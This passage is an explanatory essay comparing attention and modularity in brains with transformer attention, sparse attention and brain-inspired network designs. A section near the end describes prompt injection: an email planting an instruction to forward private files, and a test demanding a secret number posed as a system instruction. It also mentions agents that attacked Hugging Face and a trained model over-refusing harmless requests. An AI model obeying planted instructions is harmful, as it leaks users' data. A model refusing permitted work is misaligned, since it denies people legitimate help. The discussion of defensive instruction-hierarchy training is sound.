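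The likeness is real, but dividing by a pooled total is a very general operation. Neuroscientists introduced normalisation in the early 1990s to explain how visual neurons suppress one another even without attention, and Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution later reused it for attention. The router in a mixture of experts and the final step that computes a language model's next-token probabilities also divide by a pooled total, and engineers don't call either of them attention. The brain's version counts as *attention* because of the gain $A$, which follows a goal or a salient stimulus. An attention layer has no separate gain, only a score for how well a query and a key match.

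The two formulas also produce different things, a neuron's response in the brain model and a weight that the layer uses to blend values in a transformer. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that the blend always lies within the range of the values that go into it, so doubling a score can bring the output closer to "kettle" but can't strengthen the kettle's signal.

The attention layer also resembles brain processes other than attention. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, the layer closely approximates a model of how brains retrieve memories. Lindsay thinks its closest psychological parallel may be priming, in which reading "hospital" makes "doctor" easier to recognise. Both comparisons fit the kettle sentence rather well, since the layer retrieves information from earlier words and uses it to change the meaning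 of "it".

### Capacity, parallel patterns and control

A person can follow only a few objects at once, and *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) describes such limits as one of the clearest differences between human attention and transformers. A transformer has a maximum input length, but within it a full attention layer compares every token with every earlier one. For one OpenAI model, the maximum is 131,072 tokens, which requires about 8.6 billion comparisons for each attention pattern in a full layer. To reduce this computation, every other layer compares each token only with others in a span of 128 tokens.

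Long inputs can still dilute attention. If the exponential of the relevant token's score is 100 times that of each other token, the relevant token gets 91% of the weight among ten other tokens but only 1% among 10,000. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) trained small transformers to compare the current item with one from $N$ steps earlier, a standard test of human working memory. As $N$ grew, accuracy fell and the attention weights became more spread out. So a transformer can have something like a capacity limit, though it comes from dilution rather than a fixed number of memory slots.

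Transformers also compute many attention patterns at once. Every token has its own query, and each layer contains several *heads*, which repeat the whole calculation with different matrices. OpenAI's two models have 64 heads in each layer. One head can link "it" to "kettle" while another links "it" to "moved". Neither link weakens the other, because each head has its own weights that add up to 1, whereas a person who attends to one target has less attention left for the others.

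The third difference is in how attention is controlled. In the brain, regions towards the front hold the current goal and send signals to visual areas. Experimenters can produce effects like those of attention by stimulating one of these regions, the frontal eye field, too weakly to move the eyes. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) observes that neuroscientists usually study the source of such signals separately from their effects, whereas a transformer's parts have to learn together. Gros thinks neuroscientists should also study the whole loop.

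A transformer has no separate component that holds a goal, but its attention can depend on one. If a prompt begins with "Find every date in this letter", the instruction affects the internal states of all later tokens, and therefore their queries. If the instruction comes after the letter, a standard language model computes the letter's keys and values without it, because tokens draw only on earlier ones. The goal can then affect what the model takes from the letter but not how it represented the letter. A person can reread the letter with the goal in mind.

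### From eye movements to transformers

Early attention systems in AI borrowed much more from neuroscience than the transformer did. *Saliency maps*, which Laurent Itti and Christof Koch helped develop, predict where people will look in a picture. The maps use detectors for features such as edges, colour and brightness, usually modelled on those in the visual system, and mark the regions that differ most from their surroundings. Computer scientists used them to decide which parts of an image to process further. The maps model only bottom-up attention, since they are the same whatever the viewer is looking for.

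In 2014, Mnih and colleagues built a network that recognised objects through a series of glimpses. Each glimpse covered a small patch of the image, sharp in the middle and blurred towards the edge, as in human vision. The network combined its glimpses so far and chose where to take the next one, much as people move their eyes around a scene. It learned to make these choices from rewards. This approach saved computation because the network never processed the whole image in detail.

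Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio were working on translation in the same year. Earlier networks had encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. Their network kept a list for each word. Before producing each word of the translation, it weighted those lists according to its current state and added them up. Lindsay considers the idea inspired by psychology in spirit. The network selected what it needed for its next step, much as top-down attention does, and a real bottleneck made the selection necessary. But a small network trained by backpropagation computed the weights, and it was not modeled on any brain circuit.

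The 2017 transformer kept the weighted sum but dropped the step-by-step network around it. Words in the input now attended to one another all at once, which made training much easier on parallel hardware. Lindsay judges that this "self-attention" has less in common with biological attention than the translation model had, because it depends less on feedback over time and is mainly used to represent each word in context, not to choose among inputs for a task. Claims that attention layers come from the cortex or from human vision are therefore true of some of the earlier models they developed from, but the change that made attention layers so successful also made them less like attention in the brain.

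### Does a transformer select anything?

Selection is a matter of degree in both transformers and brains. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, and brains often don't fully suppress what is unattended either. The unattended stimulus in the worked example keeps a response of 0.323, and in recordings attention typically raises a neuron's firing rate by only 20% to 30%. Softmax can produce much larger differences, since a token that scores 10 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. How much a head selects depends on how unevenly it spreads its weight, from no selection when all tokens get equal weight to selection about as clear as anything in the brain when one token gets 99%.

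Sparse versions of attention do set some weights to zero. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes *hard attention*, a family of variants that theorists use partly because softmax is difficult to analyse. In its simplest form, one position gets all the weight. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida propose a method that can leave weight on several tokens. If four tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the method multiplies each weight by the number of tokens, which gives 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. It then subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, leaving 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. It raises these to a power, 2 in this example, and rescales them to add up to 1. The final weights are about 0.96, 0.04, 0 and 0.

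They compare the zeros with neurons that stay silent to save energy, and call the design a step towards more biologically plausible attention. The selection is sharper, but the layer has to calculate every score before it can drop any tokens, so it still does much of the computation that selection might have saved. A 128-token window does save that computation, but it keeps the most recent tokens whether or not they are relevant.

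An ordinary attention layer therefore fits half of the definition. It favours some signals because the task requires it, but it has the capacity to process the rest. The glimpse network of 2014 fits both halves, since it had to select a location before it could process what was there. A transformer would come closer to fitting both if it made a quick estimate, using little compute, of which tokens were relevant and never processed the others in full.

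## Whether brain-like selection improves artificial networks

If the brain's way of selecting signals is useful, adding it to a network that lacks it should make the network better at something. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, ran an early test of this on VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with 20 detectors, each indicating whether one kind of object was present, and tested it on confusing pictures made by overlaying two photographs or arranging four in a grid. The detectors were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid photographs and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing.

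To make the network attend to a category, Lindsay and Miller multiplied the activity of each group of similar neurons by a gain:

$$g = 1 + \beta f.$$

Here $f$ measures how much more strongly the group responds to that category than to the average one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of attention. With $\beta = 0.75$ and a typical $f$ of 0.38, the gain is about 1.29. For a group that responds more weakly than average to the category, with $f = -0.38$, the gain is about 0.71. Applied to the last convolutional layer, these gains raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid photographs and 22.8 on the grids. Scaling activity without regard to the category did not improve accuracy, and reversing the sign of $f$ reduced it.

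These gains are large, but somewhat inflated because Lindsay and Miller picked the best strength for each category and layer. They also tried a non-biological method, using backpropagation to calculate how each group's activity should change to help the detector. It did equally well in the last layers and better in several middle ones. So gain modulation helped, but the rule neuroscientists had inferred from monkeys was not the best way to set it.

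Later work mostly qualified the result. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* (Fox, Birman and colleagues, 2023) found that the benefit in a similar network came from the gain itself. *The perceptual boost of visual attention is task-dependent in naturalistic settings* (2020) reports that the benefit varies substantially between tasks. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that separate yes-or-no detectors constrain attention less than a network that still has to choose among all 1,000 categories.

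### A network wired like the cortex

Lindsay and Miller set the gains from outside the network. In the cortex, higher areas send feedback to lower ones, and this feedback mostly changes how strongly neurons respond without making them fire. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built such feedback into a small network with four visual regions and three auditory ones. In simplified form, a neuron's activity before the final squashing function is

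$$c = a\,\big(1 + \max(0, b)\big),$$

where $a$ is the drive from lower regions and $b$ a weighted sum of activity in higher ones. A drive of 2 with feedback of 0.5 gives 3. If the drive is zero, the result is zero whatever the feedback, and because the multiplier never falls below 1, feedback can't weaken a response.

The researchers ranked regions from lower to higher using measurements of human brain tissue. They used the thickness of the cortex's upper layers as a rough guide to rank, which placed the visual regions below the auditory ones. In the brain-based network, visual regions therefore drive auditory regions, and auditory regions send back gain signals. One control reversed the ranking between sight and hearing, and three others had the direction of each connection set at random. The researchers trained each design ten times using backpropagation.

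The first task was to identify an image while a sound played. Sometimes the image was ambiguous and the sound gave the answer, and sometimes the image was clear and the sound misleading. Nothing told the network which situation it was in, so it had to learn when to use the sound and when to ignore it. A second set of tasks swapped the roles of image and sound.

The brain-based network quickly learned to ignore misleading sounds but was slow to use helpful ones. When it had to identify sounds, it was one of only two networks that learned to use helpful images. When the image and sound were both unreliable and disagreed, it tended to follow the image, even if its task was to identify the sound. People have a similar bias towards vision.

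Feedback in the cortex can also drive neurons weakly, and adding this effect improved most of the networks. Tugsbayar and colleagues compared this version of the brain-based network with a control that had the same connections, all of which drove their targets in the ordinary way. The two were about equally accurate, so good performance on these tasks did not require gain-modulating feedback.

A final experiment mixed all four tasks and gave the output region a signal indicating whether the image or the sound was the target. The brain-based network learned to ignore misleading sounds faster than every other network, but it lagged behind the others in ignoring misleading images. This looks more like a fixed preference for vision than selective attention, which should follow the goal. The preference helped partly because the sounds were fewer and easier to learn, which led some networks to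 rely on them too much. The same preference might well hurt performance if the images were easy and the sounds difficult.

Feedback did change the networks' internal processing. In the brain-based network, the auditory regions sorted sounds into distinct groups mainly when the sounds were useful, while in the network without feedback they did so even when the sounds were irrelevant. But in one of the coin-toss networks, a region meant for vision became an auditory region, and the network still did well on every task.

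Reviewers of the first version, *Top-down feedback matters*, objected that the ordinary network did about as well on nearly all tasks, learning some faster and others more slowly. In its assessment of the final paper by Tugsbayar and colleagues, the journal *eLife* credited the feedback with "modest but meaningful benefits" for learning and robustness. That seems fair, though the benefits depended on the task and the clearest effect was on the network's biases.

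### Following one voice

A better case for the brain's mechanism comes from a network trained on the cocktail party problem. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) gave the network a short recording of one speaker, then a mixture of that speaker and other sounds. They trained it to report the word the speaker said in the middle of the mixture. The network stored its average response to the first recording, then applied a high gain to the features that had responded strongly when it processed the mixture.

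The researchers never trained the network to imitate people, but it made similar mistakes. For example, it sometimes reported a word from the wrong speaker, and did so more often when both speakers were the same sex. It also predicted that moving a competing voice sideways helps a listener much more than moving it up or down, and the researchers then confirmed this in people.

They built ten versions of the network and compared each with several controls. One control received the first recording as extra input and had no built-in gains. Despite having slightly more weights (69 million against 62.6 million), it tended to recognise fewer words, and its scores differed more from people's in all ten comparisons. Another control had the gains but applied them after normalisation, the reverse of the order in the normalisation model of attention. It was about as unlike people as the network without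 gains, so the order mattered.

This is one of the few experiments in which a detail taken from neuroscience worked better than close alternatives. However, Griffith and colleagues think a large enough network with enough data could probably learn to do the same without built-in gains. Networks can usually learn what useful built-in structure provides. If so here, the brain's mechanism would save data and computation but wouldn't be necessary for the ability.

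*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback gains also speed up learning and raise accuracy in object recognition. Much of the testing used handwritten digits, and the stated aim was to understand brains rather than improve AI.

### Language models that read selectively

Large language models have recently acquired a more literal form of selection. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component called an indexer quickly estimates which tokens matter, and the attention layer then processes only those. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For the current token, the indexer gives each earlier token $s$ the score

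$$I_s = \sum_j w_j \max(0,\; q_j \cdot k_s).$$

The $q_j$ are a few short queries, $k_s$ is a short key for the earlier token, and the weights $w_j$ depend on the current token. Suppose there are two queries, with weights of 1 and 0.5. A token that matches them at 3 and −2 scores 3, because the negative match counts as zero. A token that matches them at 1 and 2 scores 2, so the first ranks higher. The layer keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is one in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens.

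DeepSeek started from a trained model that used full attention. It first trained only the indexer to predict where the full attention layers put their weight, then trained the whole model to work with the selected tokens. The new model scored about the same as its predecessor on standard tests and four points higher on an outside test of reasoning over long documents. However, it had also trained on more than 900 billion additional tokens, which could hide a small loss from the selection.

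Adding selection without retraining seems to lower accuracy a little more than training with it from the start. *RBS-Attention* (Peng, 2026) added selection this way to a model with 32 billion weights, and the model's score on RULER, a set of tests that often hide the relevant details in long irrelevant text, fell from 89.52 to 88.65. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) gives a reason to train with selection from the start. In an ordinary model, the top 20% of tokens can account for as little as 70% of the attention, so dropping the rest removes something the model had learned to use.

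The saving is largest for long texts, but the indexer still has to score every earlier token. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and three GLM-5 models among those that use this method, and reports that the scoring now takes longer than the attention computation that follows. Newer designs therefore make the scoring selective too. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Whittington (2026) groups the keys into nested clusters, so a query can skip whole clusters. At 10 million tokens, this made an attention layer in one model 4.6 times as fast at generating text and 22.7 times as fast at processing the prompt as the sparse attention it replaced, with similar accuracy.

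DeepSeek's later models combine selection with other efficiency techniques, such as merging several tokens into one stored entry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token when the text is a million tokens long. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) was trained with sparse attention from the start. When its text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter.

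DeepSeek justifies this selection by the computation that long texts require, not by analogy with the brain. Brains and data centres both have limited capacity, though, so the pressure to select is similar. Selection is much less risky for the model, because a token that the indexer skips stays in memory and the next token's query may select it, whereas someone who ignores a voice at a party can't listen to it later.

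### Distraction and conflict

A model can select tokens with little compute and still be distracted by irrelevant ones. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that adding one irrelevant sentence to a school math problem made the models of that time much less accurate. Those models are long obsolete, and current ones often find the right details in hundreds of pages of other text. A harder test uses a distraction the model has learned to respond to.

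The standard example in psychology is the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. This is difficult because reading is automatic. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a text version. The models were right 92.6% of the time when word and colour agreed, but only 55.5% of the time when they conflicted. Human accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%, so the models' drop was about 32 points larger. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the drop was only about 9 points larger than the human one, and not all nine reliably showed a larger drop than people.

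Models that process images show the same pattern. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that conflicting words made most of the six models tested worse at naming the ink colour, and that scale and training to follow instructions reduced the problem. The question "What color is the word in this image?" could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable. A more specific question changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. At least some of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

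*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested small language models with prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. The usual meaning interfered in 70% of cases when the new meaning was its opposite, and in 92% when the new meaning was arbitrary. Since interference mostly shrinks as models grow, these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which none of the three papers appears to have tested. Larger models also improved without anyone adding a brain-like control mechanism.

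### Networks that model their own attention

Another idea from neuroscience is that attention works better if the brain keeps track of it. People have a body schema, a rough internal model of where their limbs are, which helps them move. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain has a similar model of its own attention, an *attention schema*. They also use it to explain why people believe they have subjective experiences, but the experiments with networks don't test that part of the theory.

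The theory predicts that a system with such a model should also be better at working out what others are attending to. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tested several designs in groups of agents that learned together from rewards. Agents that used the schema to control their attention performed best, though the researchers call their findings preliminary.

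In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Graziano and colleagues (2024) added an attention schema to networks with transformer attention. These agents became better at classifying other agents' attention, and their own attention became easier for other agents to classify. Pairs of agents also did better at painting a scene together, a task that required them to predict each other. Making the networks more complex in general did not produce these gains, and the schema helped only with tasks that involved judging or predicting attention.

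That specificity is good evidence that the schema does what the theory predicts. It also limits the practical value, since most tasks people want AI to do don't involve guessing where another agent is looking. The second result is the most interesting for interpretability, because a network whose attention is easy for other networks to read might also be easier for people to monitor, though no one seems to have tested that. Better coordination between agents can also be harmful, as the joint attack on Hugging Face showed.

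### Can people read attention weights?

In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* challenged the idea that attention weights explain a model's output. On that view, if a model classifies a film review as positive and puts most of its weight on "superb", then "superb" decided the classification. Jain and Wallace trained text classifiers with an attention layer on top of a recurrent network, then searched for, and often found, very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. The learned weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of how much each word mattered.

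This is possible because different attention weights can produce the same output. If two words have the same value, (6, 0), the layer outputs (6, 0) however it divides its weight between them. In a recurrent network, each word's value already contains information from neighbouring words, so many values can be nearly interchangeable.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found that on some of the tasks the classifier did just as well with equal weights on every word, so the attention weights could not explain its performance there. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time, whereas a real model computes its weights for all texts by one learned rule. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give similar predictions with different weights, the alternative weights were harder to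 find and less useful as guides to which words mattered. An explanation can also be informative without being the only possible one.

Both sides had a point, because they expected different things of an explanation. An attention weight shows where a head gets its information, but not what the head takes from there or whether later layers use it. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of (0.1, 0) contributes 0.09 to the head's output, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of (6, 0) contributes 0.6. Attention sinks are an extreme case, in which a token gets far more attention than its importance to the text's meaning would justify. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites a model that put 47% of its attention on the first token, until a learned gate on the layer's output or values cut this to under 5%.

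Later researchers settled such questions by intervening in the network. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads put their weight on "Mary", which suggested that they copy the name to the output. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the heads' activity and measuring the effect on the answer. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began copying the name instead. The weights had suggested good hypotheses, but only the interventions could show which were right.

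### Whose instructions count

Selection also matters for alignment. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. The assistant should report the instruction, perhaps with a warning, and not obey it. A model that can't tell its user's instructions from text it is merely reading has failed to select what should control its behaviour. This mistake is easy to make because the model receives the request and the email as one sequence of tokens, with only special markers to show where each part came from.

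Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank the sources of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from highest to lowest: platform rules, developer instructions, settings for a particular user, the user's message, and documents and tool output. The model must follow the higher level when two conflict and both when they are compatible.

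In a typical exercise from *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), the developer tells the model to identify the language of whatever the user writes, and the user asks in English for a summary. The model should answer "English". In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a separate language model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the developer's instructions. Training rewarded the model for working out which parts of a request it should still follow.

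In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model became much harder to mislead, even by kinds of attack left out of the training, but it also refused some harmless requests. The problem remains, however, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers new training data for frontier models. One of its examples includes a demand for a secret number, presented as a high-priority system instruction. To withhold the number, the model has to judge the demand's authority by where it came from rather than by how it is worded.

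This is selection by authority, and better selection by relevance would not replace it. The dangerous sentence in the email may be highly relevant to a summary, so a good indexer should pick it out. The model also cannot ignore the email, because it has to understand the email to summarise it. It needs to use the sentence as information without following it as a command.

*CogBattery* found that language models remembered the source of a statement more accurately than people did, at least when nobody was trying to disguise it. Knowing the source may therefore not be the hard part of rejecting a planted instruction, since a model can have the information it needs and still obey. Zador described this gap between knowing and caring in the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

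## Whether resemblance to the brain explains the gains

In 2023 a group of neuroscientists and computer scientists wrote that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver of progress" in AI, and that faster progress therefore requires investment in NeuroAI, the field that joins the two. *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes this argument in order to question it. Useful borrowing in the past doesn't show that the next idea from the brain will help. To expect a gain from copying a particular feature, such as modularity, an engineer has to believe four things:

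1. Brains do something that AI systems can't do, or do it far more cheaply.
2. The feature is the reason they can.
3. The feature still works without the rest of the brain.
4. It helps a system that runs on different hardware and learns in a different way.

### What brains do better

Brains and language models differ most clearly in how much data and energy they need to learn. Salatiello notes that language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which would take an above-average reader 5,000 to 50,000 years to read without stopping. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. A 20-watt brain uses 3.15 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, about 1/400 as much.

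The energy comparison overstates AI's disadvantage because all of GPT-3's users shared one training run, while each person has to grow their own brain. Divided among 1,000 users, the training energy comes to about 1.3 megawatt-hours each. The brain also starts with whatever it inherited through evolution, and it learns from years of sights and sounds that a word count leaves out.

A sceptic can add that the list of things only brains can do keeps getting shorter. Salatiello says AI systems still struggle with unfamiliar inputs, new combinations of skills and forgetting, but the studies cited for this date from 2024 or earlier. AI's need for enormous amounts of data has lasted better as a contrast with brains, as has the fact that most deployed models stop learning. These two differences are enough to sustain the argument for brain-like design, but an advocate then has to pick features that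 would help with them.

### Why the brain has the feature

A brain can have a feature for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Salatiello reviews several explanations of why living things are modular. A harmful mutation that affects only one module is less likely to kill the animal, and evolution can improve the parts separately. In simulations by Kashtan and Alon (2005), networks became modular when the goals kept changing but the subgoals stayed the same. Clune and colleagues (2013) got modular networks in a constant environment just by penalizing connections. An ordinary artificial network doesn't reproduce, and its training doesn't penalize long connections, so it may not benefit from modularity in the ways an animal does.

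But engineers face a problem similar to evolution's, since they also improve complicated systems in stages. Salatiello cites Baldwin and Clark's (1999) list of six operations that modular design allows, including replacing a module with a better one, leaving one out, and reusing one in another system. These operations mostly benefit the developer. They could make an AI system easier to maintain without making it more capable.

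The body may also account for some of the gains. In the workshop paper by Zador and colleagues, the neuroscientist Bing Brunton argues that nervous systems evolved together with bodies and that their ultimate purpose is to coordinate movement. Brunton wants AI to adopt feedback and the mechanics of particular bodies along with modularity. If Brunton is right, modularity alone may bring little of the benefit. The order of learning could matter as well. Infants first watch, then find out what their own movements cause, and then experiment.

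Sometimes neuroscientists don't even agree that the brain has the feature. In the theory of predictive coding, each level of the brain's sensory system predicts its own input and passes only the errors upwards. Zador and colleagues think that predicting the results of one's own actions may be the brain's main strategy, but acknowledge that the direct evidence from neurons is still contested.

The label "brain-inspired" makes such problems easy to miss. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) raises the question of which part of the brain a design is meant to imitate, since the hippocampus deals with memory and the primary visual cortex with simple visual features. An engineer can test a claim about one of these computations, but it's much less clear how to test a claim about "the brain" as a whole.

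### Systems that combine the features

The brain's features may also depend on one another. Hebb's rule, for example, makes weights grow without limit unless it is paired with a correction such as Oja's. Some researchers have therefore combined several features in one system, which also lets them investigate which features produce the gains.

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) built a network from small recurrent modules that compete for the input. They assume that the world consists of mostly separate causal processes. For example, two balls bouncing around a box follow their own paths until they collide, so a network could use a separate module for each ball and let the modules communicate when the balls collide.

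At each time step, every module compares its query with the key of the current input and with the key of an empty input, which always scores zero. If module $k$ gives the real input a score of $s_k$, its attention weight on that input is

$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_k}+1}.$$

Suppose three modules have scores of 2, 0.5 and −1, and so weights of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27. If only two modules may be active, the first two process the input and update their states, while the third keeps its state. The active modules can then read from the others through another attention step.

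In one test, networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. The researchers trained them on 14 by 14 pixel images, then tested them on larger ones. At 19 by 19, an ordinary recurrent network with the same number of hidden units got about 52% right. Six modules that were all active got about 56%, and six modules with only four active at a time got about 73%. This suggests that selecting which modules were active mattered much more than dividing the network into modules. But with five active, accuracy was only about 43%, worse than the ordinary network, so accuracy did not rise steadily as fewer modules were active. All of these figures are averages over three runs.

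The claim about causes has less support. In tests like this one the network only observes, and observation alone can't identify causes. A module might track one ball accurately without representing what would happen if someone grabbed it. Modules also don't reliably divide the work as intended. Mittal and colleagues later found this in modular networks that had to learn the division.

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) follows up on this design by changing how the modules communicate. It borrows from global workspace theory, which holds that specialized parts of the brain compete to put information in a small shared space that all of them can read. The network's modules likewise compete to write to a few memory slots, and every module then reads the slots. If each of 100 modules read from all the others directly, this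 would take 9,900 comparisons per step. With eight slots, writing and reading take about 1,600.

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues argue that limited capacity is useful in itself because it encourages modules to specialise. If so, the brain's bottleneck would be worth copying even on a computer that doesn't need one. Béna and Goodman's results with scarce resources are consistent with this argument. However, large language models now get much of the saving in computation from sparse attention, without a workspace.

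Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that combines more of the brain's features than either of these networks. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what possible actions would do, and an actor searches for actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost. Part of the cost comes from fixed drives and part from a trainable critic, which predicts future costs. A short-term memory stores recent states. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task, much as top-down attention does.

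LeCun's paper is a proposal without experiments, so it has no ablations. The closest thing to a test is the robot planner V-JEPA 2, which used a photograph of the goal instead of drives and worked without a configurator or a critic. Longer tasks may require those parts, but the robot's success doesn't show that they do.

The features can also interfere with each other. Continual backpropagation keeps a network plastic by replacing the neurons that have recently contributed the least. In a modular network, those neurons may belong to a module whose subject hasn't come up lately. An inactive neuron's usefulness score shrinks by 1% at every update, so less than 1% of it remains after 500 updates, and the algorithm might dismantle a useful module. An engineer could exempt idle modules, but would then need another way to find the dead ones.

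Ordinary training can also blur modules, since the usual loss doesn't reward a network for keeping them apart. AlKhamissi and colleagues' brain-labelled experts stayed distinct through a single stage of general training, but modules would be much harder to keep separate in a model that kept learning for years.

### Different hardware and different training

Brains have to work with slow cells and mostly local connections. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI has gained by taking advantage of computers' freedom from these limits. A decade ago, recurrent networks inspired by the brain seemed the natural choice for speech and language. The transformer replaced them by dropping recurrence. It doesn't track time internally, and instead marks each token with its position. A chatbot therefore can't wait ten seconds before answering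 unless it has a program to count them.

An attention layer also multiplies activities by other activities, while most operations in neural networks multiply activities by weights. According to the essay, neurons could multiply activities together only awkwardly. An engineer who had insisted on biological plausibility might therefore have rejected the design, even though a digital computer does this multiplication as easily as any other.

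*The New Associationism* (2026) credits deep learning's successes to networks with many layers trained by backpropagation, usually in specific forms such as transformers, and not to artificial neural networks in general. Backpropagation is one of the least brain-like parts of these systems, so their success is rather weak evidence that they succeeded because they resemble the brain.

Some ideas borrowed from the brain also work in computers. The same essay in The Transmitter lists convolution, reinforcement learning, the storage of information in connection weights, and *dropout*, which switches off units at random during training, much as a synapse sometimes fails to transmit a signal. Each can be written in a few lines of code without copying the surrounding biology.

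A feature probably has a better chance of carrying over if it addresses a limit that brains and computers share, as sparse attention does. Differences between bodies also matter. Zador and colleagues note that an architecture designed for one body plan can fail on a robot with a very different shape, and that the failures reveal which assumptions about the body were built into the design.

### The bitter lesson

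Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, raises a broader objection in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computation then overtook those systems. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat rules based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, researchers should stop trying to build them in and instead build methods that can discover them.

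Sutton's bitter lesson counts against some kinds of borrowing from the brain much more than others. Designing separate experts for language, logic, social understanding and world knowledge builds in a conclusion about how to divide thought. Plasticity is a way of discovering things, so the argument doesn't count against it. A mixture of experts may even be an application of the bitter lesson, because the experts' roles are learned in training. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution, so a little built-in structure can last.

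The case for more structure rests mainly on scarce data. Computation has become cheaper for decades, but a robot still has to move for an hour to produce an hour of recordings. Building in an assumption that fits the problem, for example by using separate modules for colour and shape, can replace many examples. Built-in gains helped Griffith and colleagues' listening network, but they might be unnecessary with enough data, so the structure is worth having if the data run out before that point.

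Neuroscientists are now having this debate about their own field. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section describes an article in which nine experts consider whether to "accept" the bitter lesson and train large models on vast neural datasets to make sense of the brain's complexity. If large models turn out to describe the brain best, engineers may find it harder to extract a few simple principles to copy.

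### If training gets there by itself

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes how, in vision, hearing and language, the better a network does at the task it has learned, the better its internal activity usually predicts brain recordings. A plausible explanation is that hard tasks have few good solutions. Far fewer networks can recognise a thousand kinds of object than can tell black from white, so evolution and gradient descent may find similar solutions to the harder task.

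To measure the resemblance, researchers predict each recorded response $r$ from a weighted sum of the activity $u_i$ of the network's units:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i a_i u_i.$$

They fit the weights $a_i$ to part of the brain data. This method can miss exactly the kind of resemblance that matters for modularity. Suppose one network has separate units $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a brain cell's response is $2u_1 - u_2$. Another network has only the mixtures $v_1 = u_1 + u_2$ and $v_2 = u_1 - u_2$. It predicts the cell just as well, because

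$$0.5v_1 + 1.5v_2 = 2u_1 - u_2.$$

A high score therefore shows that the two systems contain similar information, but not that they divide it into similar parts. Evidence about the parts has to come from experiments such as Han and colleagues' ablations of language models.

If training does find the brain's solutions, brains are a good guide to what works, because they suggest that a solution exists and roughly what it looks like. But engineers then have less need to copy the brain, since they can choose a hard enough task and let training find the solution. The brain is therefore most useful where training has not converged on the brain's solution, as with lifelong learning. In those cases, however, there is no convergence to give us reason to think that the brain's solution is the best one for a computer.

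The correlation also doesn't show that making a network more brain-like on purpose would improve its performance, because better performance may cause the resemblance. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin have translated published claims about networks and brains into formal logic to check this sort of reasoning. A network that worked as the brain does would predict brain activity, but a network that predicts brain activity doesn't necessarily work as the brain does, because networks that work differently could make the same predictions.

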